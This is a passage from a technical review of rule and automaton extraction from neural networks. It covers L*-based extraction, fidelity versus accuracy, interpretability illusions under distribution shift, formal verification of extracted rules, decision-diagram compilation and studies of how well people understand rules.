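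A network can answer membership queries, but there are infinitely many strings, so testing cannot settle an equivalence query. Weiss and colleagues therefore looked for counterexamples by dividing the network's hidden vectors into a few regions, which gave a second, rougher automaton. Whenever the two automata classified a string differently, they ran it through the network. If L*'s automaton was wrong, the string was a counterexample. Otherwise, the regions were too coarse and the algorithm split one of them. This search uses the network's hidden vectors, so the method is not purely pedagogical, but L* still builds every state in the final automaton from the network's answers.

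The method worked well when a small automaton existed. It found the correct automaton in under two seconds for each of seven networks trained on the Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over 0 and 1. In 54 further tests with randomly generated languages, each limited to 30 seconds, it recovered the exact language 36 times.

It also exposed errors that ordinary tests had missed. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. But the method could not summarise this network. L* treats every answer as exact, so each irregularity in the network's answers adds states. After about three minutes, L* had proposed an automaton with 134 states that did little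 better than chance on the training strings. Even when the search finds no more counterexamples, the automaton may not match the network. In one test, the method stopped at a two-state automaton that described its network poorly.

No finite automaton can recognise balanced brackets, because brackets can nest to any depth. Weiss and colleagues' automata reached a depth of eight, gaining one level with each counterexample. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) instead extract visibly pushdown grammars, which can describe nesting of any depth. Their method needs only yes-or-no answers from the network, so it also works on transformers. They point out that an earlier method tested networks only on well-formed strings, so it could not detect strange behaviour on others. Their method samples more widely and estimates how far the network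 departs from any visibly pushdown grammar.

Natural language's large vocabulary is another problem, because an automaton with ten states and 50,000 tokens has half a million transitions to learn. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) presents an algorithm for very large or even infinite alphabets. The algorithm learns from recorded runs of the network instead of choosing its own queries.

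### The same answers from different workings

The main objection to all these methods is that a network may work differently from the rules that match its answers. If two networks give the same answer to every input, no method that uses only answers can tell them apart. The XOR network that inverts every bit would yield the same rules as one that reads the bits correctly. Similarly, rules extracted from the driving network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights would not show engineers that its red-light detector is unsafe to reuse in an ambulance.

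This mistake can be easier to make with a decision tree, because the tree looks like a sequence of steps. A TREPAN tree may test for pedestrians before red lights, but only because the pedestrian test had the higher information gain. The network doesn't have to process them in that order or represent either one separately.

For some purposes, though, only the network's behaviour matters. A bank that wants to know whether its lending model rejects young applicants needs only the model's answers. A network that accepts "25.net" as an email address is wrong however it reaches that answer. If a hospital replaces a network with the extracted rules, the network's inner workings no longer affect any patient. An outside auditor may also have access only to the answers.

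This reply holds only if the rules match the network on the inputs that matter, which can be hard to establish. Exact agreement can be hard to check even with full access to a model. Vidal and Ferry cite a proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether a single decision tree always gives the same answer as an ensemble of trees. With only the network's answers, proving agreement requires a further assumption. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) describes a classic result, the W-method, which constructs a finite set of tests from an automaton. Any system that passes them all must behave identically to the automaton on every input, provided it has no more states than the automaton. A recurrent network may have far more states than the automaton extracted from it, so it could pass all these tests and still differ on a longer string.

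## How to tell whether extracted rules are true to the network

Proving that rules agree with a network on every possible input is usually too hard, so most researchers test the rules on a sample of inputs and report their fidelity. If R(x) is the answer that the rules give for an input x, N(x) is the network's answer, and D is the distribution of the inputs, then

fidelity = P(R(x) = N(x)), with x drawn from D

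The same rules can have high fidelity under one input distribution and low fidelity under another. Odense and d'Avila Garcez give the example of a unit with two yes-or-no inputs, weights of 1 and −0.5, and a constant of 1. Its sum is always positive, so the unit is always on. The rule "on if the first input is on or the second is off" is wrong only when the first input is off and the second is on. If all four input patterns are equally common, the rule's fidelity is 75%. If the pattern it gets wrong occurs once in a thousand inputs, its fidelity is 99.9%, and if that is the only pattern that occurs, its fidelity is 0%.

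### Fidelity and related measures

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) proposed four criteria for the quality of extracted rules: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Soundness and completeness are also common criteria.

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | How often do the rules give the network's answer? |
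| Accuracy | How often do the rules give the right answer? |
| Soundness | When a rule applies, does the network always give that rule's answer? |
| Completeness | For what share of inputs does at least one rule apply? |
| Consistency | Do rules extracted after different training runs classify test inputs the same way? |
| Comprehensibility | How easily can people understand and use the rules? |

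Thrun's 10,000 rules for the robot arm, for example, were perfectly sound but only 84.4% complete. Adding a default answer for inputs the rules don't cover makes any rule set complete, but the default may be unsound.

Researchers use some of these terms differently. El Mekkaoui and colleagues define completeness as in the table, but *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) notes that some papers use it to mean fidelity. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) calls a set of rules consistent if they do not contradict each other, a definition unrelated to repeated training.

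### What fidelity implies about accuracy

Fidelity limits how far the accuracy of the rules can be from that of the network. Whenever the rules are right and the network is wrong, the two disagree. The rules can therefore be right, at most, on every input that the network gets right and on every input where the two disagree:

accuracy of rules ≤ accuracy of network + (1 − fidelity)

The same argument works with the rules and the network swapped, so their accuracies differ by at most 1 − fidelity. If a network is 90% accurate and the rules have a fidelity of 95%, the rules are between 85% and 95% accurate. All three figures must be measured on data from the same distribution.

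Equal accuracy implies much less about fidelity, since two models that are both 90% accurate can still disagree on 20% of inputs.

### High scores that show little

Imagine that a hospital uses a network to screen 3,000 patients. The network answers "ill" for 300 of them and "healthy" for the rest, and it is right about 2,700. Someone extracts rules that agree with it on 2,850 patients, or 95%:

| Patients | Number | Rules agree with the network |
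|---|---|---|
| All | 3,000 | 2,850 (95.0%) |
| Network answers "healthy" | 2,700 | 2,640 (97.8%) |
| Network answers "ill" | 300 | 210 (70.0%) |
| Network is right | 2,700 | 2,670 (98.9%) |
| Network is wrong | 300 | 180 (60.0%) |

A single rule that always predicts "healthy" would have a fidelity of 90%, disagreeing with the network on 300 patients. The extracted rules disagree on 150, which is still half as many. They also miss 30% of the patients the network classifies as ill and reproduce only 60% of the network's mistakes. A doctor who wants to know why the network raises false alarms could therefore learn much less from these rules than one would expect from their 95% fidelity.

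The rules are correct for 2,790 patients (93%), so they are more accurate than the network. High accuracy can also hide gaps. Leandro's formula for MONK-3 omits a clause of the definition and still scores 97.2%, because that clause affects few of the robots.

Extracted rules can agree with the network on every input in a sample and still disagree with it on others. If the rate of disagreement is p, the chance of finding no disagreements in 3,000 independent tests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. For p = 0.1%, this is about 5%. Finding none on 3,000 random inputs therefore rules out rates above roughly 0.1% with 95% confidence, but a rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 disagreements among a million patients. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million tests without a disagreement.

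This calculation assumes that the test inputs are new, random draws from D. It doesn't hold if the same inputs were used to fit the rules or choose the extraction method's settings. It also doesn't apply to other distributions, such as patients at a different hospital.

### Simplified models on new data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested what happens when the data change. They trained small two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets of 20 types, up to ten levels deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers then simplified the second attention layer in three ways:

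- They kept only the few directions along which the query and key vectors vary most.
- They grouped the vectors into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster, as many methods for extracting automata from recurrent networks do.
- They gave all the attention to the token with the highest score.

With only four directions left, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Clustering had a similar effect. Someone who studied either simplified model would have underestimated how well the network handles new patterns.

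The third simplification misled in the opposite direction. It matched the original on new patterns, but it was slightly more accurate than the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the original got about 75% right. A simplification can therefore be faithful to the original on one kind of new data but not on another.

The researchers also trained four-layer models to predict the next character of Java programs, and simplified one attention head at a time. They measured agreement as how often the prediction stayed the same in cases that the original model got right. Agreement was lower on other programming languages than on Java, but no lower on Java code with deeper nesting. It fell most when they simplified a head that helps to copy words from earlier in the program. Agreement on repeated words then fell to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unfamiliar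 language.

One likely cause is that a simplification keeps whatever varies most in familiar data, so it can drop features that vary little there but may matter elsewhere. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When its activations were reduced to two directions, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the hard one until at least four directions were kept.

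These models were small, and their simplified versions were not rules. But rules simplify a network too, and Li and colleagues' logic circuits also matched their networks less often on unfamiliar tweets.

### Explaining a network or replacing it

Under the framework of Andrews and colleagues, extracted rules should have both high fidelity and high accuracy. Zhou argued that this is sometimes impossible. When a network gives a wrong answer, the rules must either repeat the error, which lowers accuracy, or differ from the network, which lowers fidelity. In his own earlier work, one setting of an extraction algorithm gave high fidelity with moderate accuracy, and another gave the reverse.

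He concluded that researchers were confusing two goals. Some want an accurate model that people can read, and use the network only as a step towards it. He calls this rule extraction *using* neural networks and would not evaluate it on fidelity. Others want to understand the network itself, which he calls rule extraction *for* neural networks. He argues that they should ignore accuracy, and that rules more accurate than the network are even a bad sign because they do not show how the network behaves.

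Fidelity and accuracy conflict more when the network makes more mistakes. When the network gets an input wrong, the rules can match either the network or the correct answer, but not both. With a 90% accurate network, fidelity and accuracy can therefore add up to at most 190%. Rules that score 80% on both can still improve on both. The hospital's rules score 95% and 93%, so they are close to the limit, and most further gains in one score would reduce the other.

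The goal also affects which examples the rules should fit. Leaving out examples that the network gets wrong, as Li and colleagues did, makes sense only if the rules are meant to replace the network.

Zhou's advice to ignore one of the scores goes slightly too far. Suppose a hospital wants accurate rules and has many new patients whose true diagnoses it doesn't know. If it has good reason to think its network is 99% accurate on such patients, and the rules agree with the network on 98% of them, the rules must be at least 97% accurate. Fidelity is useful here even though the goal is prediction. Similarly, someone who wants to explain a network needs the true answers to find its mistakes and check whether the rules reproduce them.

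Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, agrees with Zhou and argues that the problem is worse for agents, such as a network that drives a car. An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so rules that act slightly differently from the network soon face different situations. Fidelity then depends on whether researchers measure it in situations the network gets into, situations the rules get into, or a selection that seems important. Accuracy has no direct equivalent for agents, because there is often no single correct action, only a better or worse result over time.

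In Bewley's earlier experiments with simulated cars, the largest decision trees matched the original driver on over 99.9% of unseen examples, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. If a car makes ten decisions a second, 99.9% agreement still allows a different action every 100 seconds, and after that the car may be somewhere the original driver would never have taken it.

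Bewley also questions a study that used a tree to prove that a network was stable and robust. The tree was trained to imitate the network in the situations that the tree itself met. The network may meet different situations, so a property of the tree need not hold for the network.

Even perfect fidelity is not enough to explain a network, because it means only that the rules give the same answers. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* calls this external fidelity, and uses internal fidelity for agreement in how the two models reach their answers. One common test of internal fidelity compares how the two models rank the importance of their inputs. This is weak evidence, because models with the same ranking can still give different answers. For example, A and B are equally important in both "A and B" and "A or B", but the two rules disagree on two of the four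 input patterns.

### Proving that a rule holds

For a small network, testing every possible input shows conclusively whether the extracted rules match it. With 60 yes-or-no inputs, though, a computer checking a million patterns a second would take more than 36,000 years.

Wurm studied how hard it is to check a rule without trying every input. The rules have the form φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where φ is a condition on the input and ψ is a condition on the network's output. A single counterexample refutes such a rule and is easy to verify. One can prove that no counterexample exists by checking each on-off pattern of the ReLU units for an input that breaks the rule. Each check is fast because the network is linear within a pattern, but k units have 2ᵏ patterns. Wurm proves that the problem is coNP-complete, so a method that is fast in every case is very unlikely to exist.

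Even simple rules present this difficulty. Wurm's proof for ReLU networks uses only the rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, then the output is below 1". The result also covers M-of-N rules and monotonicity rules, such as "if everything else is equal, higher blood pressure never lowers the estimated risk". To check a monotonicity rule, Wurm combines two copies of the network into one larger network, with one copy for each of the two patients being compared.

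Thrun's interval method proved rules about trained networks in 1994, and *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) describes an algorithm whose rule list gives the same answer as the network on every input. Wurm nevertheless writes that, to his knowledge, nobody had tried to verify extracted rules before. Exact rules can be too long to read, as they are for the unit that takes a majority vote.

Proofs about particular networks are possible even though the problem is hard in the worst case. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a method in which a solver takes a circuit from a transformer, a readable program and a set of inputs, and searches for an input in the set on which the circuit and the program differ. The solver either returns one or proves that there is none. If the circuit is too complicated for the solver, a simpler model can be used in its place. A computer checks the simpler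 model against the circuit's recorded answers, and the solver checks the program against the simpler model. If both checks succeed on every input in the set, the program matches the circuit on all of them.

The proof applies to the circuit with exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds numbers when it runs the real model. The proof also covers only the chosen inputs. If the circuit is only part of the transformer, the proof doesn't show whether the circuit accounts for the whole model's behaviour.

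*Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) describes a proof that covers groups of any finite size. The proof gives each logical condition intervals that are guaranteed to contain the network's values whenever the condition holds. One network learned the concept "has a father" from family relations. Its output is between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for anyone without a father and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for anyone with one. A positive output means "yes", so the rule is exact for every family.

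The method can cover every size because the network caps some of its sums. If each qualifying relative adds at least 0.3 to a sum capped at 1, four relatives reach the cap and a fifth changes nothing. The proof then needs to cover only zero, one, two, three, and four or more relatives. But the training procedure accepts a network only if this extraction succeeds, so the extraction's success does not show that the method would work on an ordinary network.

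### Turning a network into a diagram

Compilation translates a whole network into a form that makes such questions easy to answer. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, do this for networks whose inputs and units are all either 0 or 1. One of their target forms is the ordered binary decision diagram, which works like a decision tree that tests the inputs in a fixed order, except that branches merge when the rest of the tree would be the same.

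Merging can save a lot of space. To decide whether at least 11 of 21 inputs are on, a diagram only has to track how many inputs so far were on and how many were off. Each count can be anything from 0 to 10 before the answer is settled, so the diagram needs 11 × 11 = 121 questions instead of 352,716 ANDs.

Ordinary weights are harder to compile. In general, a unit with n inputs is only guaranteed to fit in a diagram of around 2^(n/2) nodes. If the weights and the threshold T are whole numbers, the size grows only in proportion to n × W, where W is |T| plus the sum of the weights' absolute values. Shi and colleagues therefore multiply the weights by a constant and drop the decimals. This let them compile networks with hundreds of inputs, compared with dozens in earlier work. The result is exact for the truncated weights, but these may give different answers from the original weights on some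 inputs.

Even after each unit is compiled, the combined diagram for the whole network can still become very large. If both the network and the rules can be compiled, a computer can count exactly how many input patterns they disagree on. This count gives the rules' fidelity when all inputs are equally likely. Almost all possible black-and-white images would look like static, so this measure might be a poor guide to fidelity on photographs.

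*BDD4BNN* (2021) describes how to compile a network into a decision diagram for one region of inputs at a time, such as all the images that differ from a given one in at most three pixels. An image of 784 black or white pixels has about 80 million such variants, and the diagram covers them all. It can also be used to find small sets of pixel values that guarantee the network's answer within the region. Vidal and Ferry likewise note that there are many options between agreement on every input and agreement on a finite sample.

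### How well people use rules

Proofs and fidelity scores do not show whether people can understand the rules. Most papers estimate comprehensibility by counting rules and conditions, but a few experiments have measured it directly.

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary rules and oblique rules, whose conditions are weighted sums. Participants classified cases, checked statements against a model, and decided whether two models were equivalent. Tables gave significantly better accuracy, speed and confidence, and most participants found them easiest to use. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) point out in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* that the participants were all business students with no experience of any of the formats, so experts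 might have done best with a different one.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which kinds of complexity slow readers down. They wrote sets of rules about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants worked out a recommendation from the rules, checked one they were given, or said whether a given recommendation would still be right after one fact changed. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed responses from the 367 who passed the practice questions and met the other criteria.

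The table shows how much each change added to the time that people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rules | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more intermediate concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| Defining the concepts on separate lines | 7.9 s | 13 s |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

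A new concept therefore added about as much time as five or six extra lines. Concepts had a statistically significant effect in both settings, lines and terms in only one, and repetition in neither. None of the changes clearly affected how many questions participants got right, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy before speed. They made more errors when asked about a changed fact than when asked to work out a recommendation.

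When rules are extracted layer by layer, eliminating the hidden units by substitution can turn one rule into millions, but keeping them gives the reader many intermediate concepts to learn. Every concept in the experiment had a clear definition in familiar words, so a condition on an unnamed hidden unit would probably take even longer to understand.

Piltaver and colleagues asked 69 people up to 98 questions each about decision trees with 3 to 11 leaves, and 52 people answered them all. People rated trees with more leaves as harder, with a correlation of 0.97 across 11 trees. But the time they needed depended most on how far down the tree they had to read, so a large tree can be quick to use if most cases end near the top.

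On a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant that one tree was much easier to understand, people also preferred meaningful names to random ones by 1.54 on average. They preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by only slightly more, 1.92. This is direct evidence that a short set of rules about unnamed units may not be easy to read.

Experience made a difference on harder tasks. When people had to use a tree to discover something about unusual cases, data-mining experts were right 89% of the time and students 64%. A test on students may therefore underestimate how useful a tree is to experts.

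Rule counts are a reasonable stand-in when the rules share a format, use familiar inputs and contain no intermediate concepts. They are a poor way to compare an M-of-N rule with a list of ANDs, or a rule about blood pressure with one about hidden unit 17. These experiments also used models that people could read directly, so they did not test whether reading extracted rules helps people predict what the original network will do.

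### What reviews and evaluations measure

Recent reviews help people find an extraction method but don't show which one gives the most faithful rules. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, classify 132 methods by their purpose, how they work, and the data and models they accept, and record which have usable software. Vidal and Ferry's 2026 survey treats extraction as an optimisation problem and points out that existing solvers for the best small tree or rule list could use the network's outputs in place of the true labels, and so find the rules with the best balance of fidelity and size. These solvers would still optimise fidelity only on the inputs they are given.

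Studies from 2025 and 2026 measure different things, which makes their results hard to compare. Some report only the accuracy of their rules, as Geng and colleagues do for their transformer. Others, such as Gamal El-Din and colleagues, also report fidelity. Li and colleagues come closest to a full evaluation because they measure agreement on both familiar and unfamiliar tweets, include a simple baseline and repeat their runs.

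### What to report

Readers can judge an extraction if its authors report the following:

1. **The purpose.** This is either to explain the network or to replace it, and it decides whether fidelity or accuracy is the main result.
2. **The test inputs.** The report should say where they came from, how many there were, and whether any of them helped to fit the rules or choose the settings.
3. **Fidelity with a margin of error and baselines.** For the hospital's rules, this would be 95%, give or take 0.8 percentage points, against 90% for always answering "healthy". Rules learned from the true labels without the network are another useful baseline, because they show how much agreement comes simply from learning the same task.
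4. **A breakdown.** Fidelity should appear separately for each answer, and for inputs that the network gets right and wrong. If a default rule covers some inputs, their share belongs here too.
5. **Results on other data.** These should include the kinds of change that users are likely to meet, as well as a deliberate search for disagreements.
6. **Variation between runs.** Repeating the extraction on the same network shows how stable the method is. Retraining the network as well shows whether the rules describe the task or only one particular network.
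7. **The scope of any proof.** The report should state which inputs the proof covers, and whether it applies to the original network, a version with rounded weights, or only a part of it.
8. **What a reader has to understand.** This includes the number of rules and conditions, how many of them a typical case requires, and how many refer to something without a familiar name. If the rules are meant for doctors, the best evidence is a test in which doctors use them to predict the network's answers for new patients.
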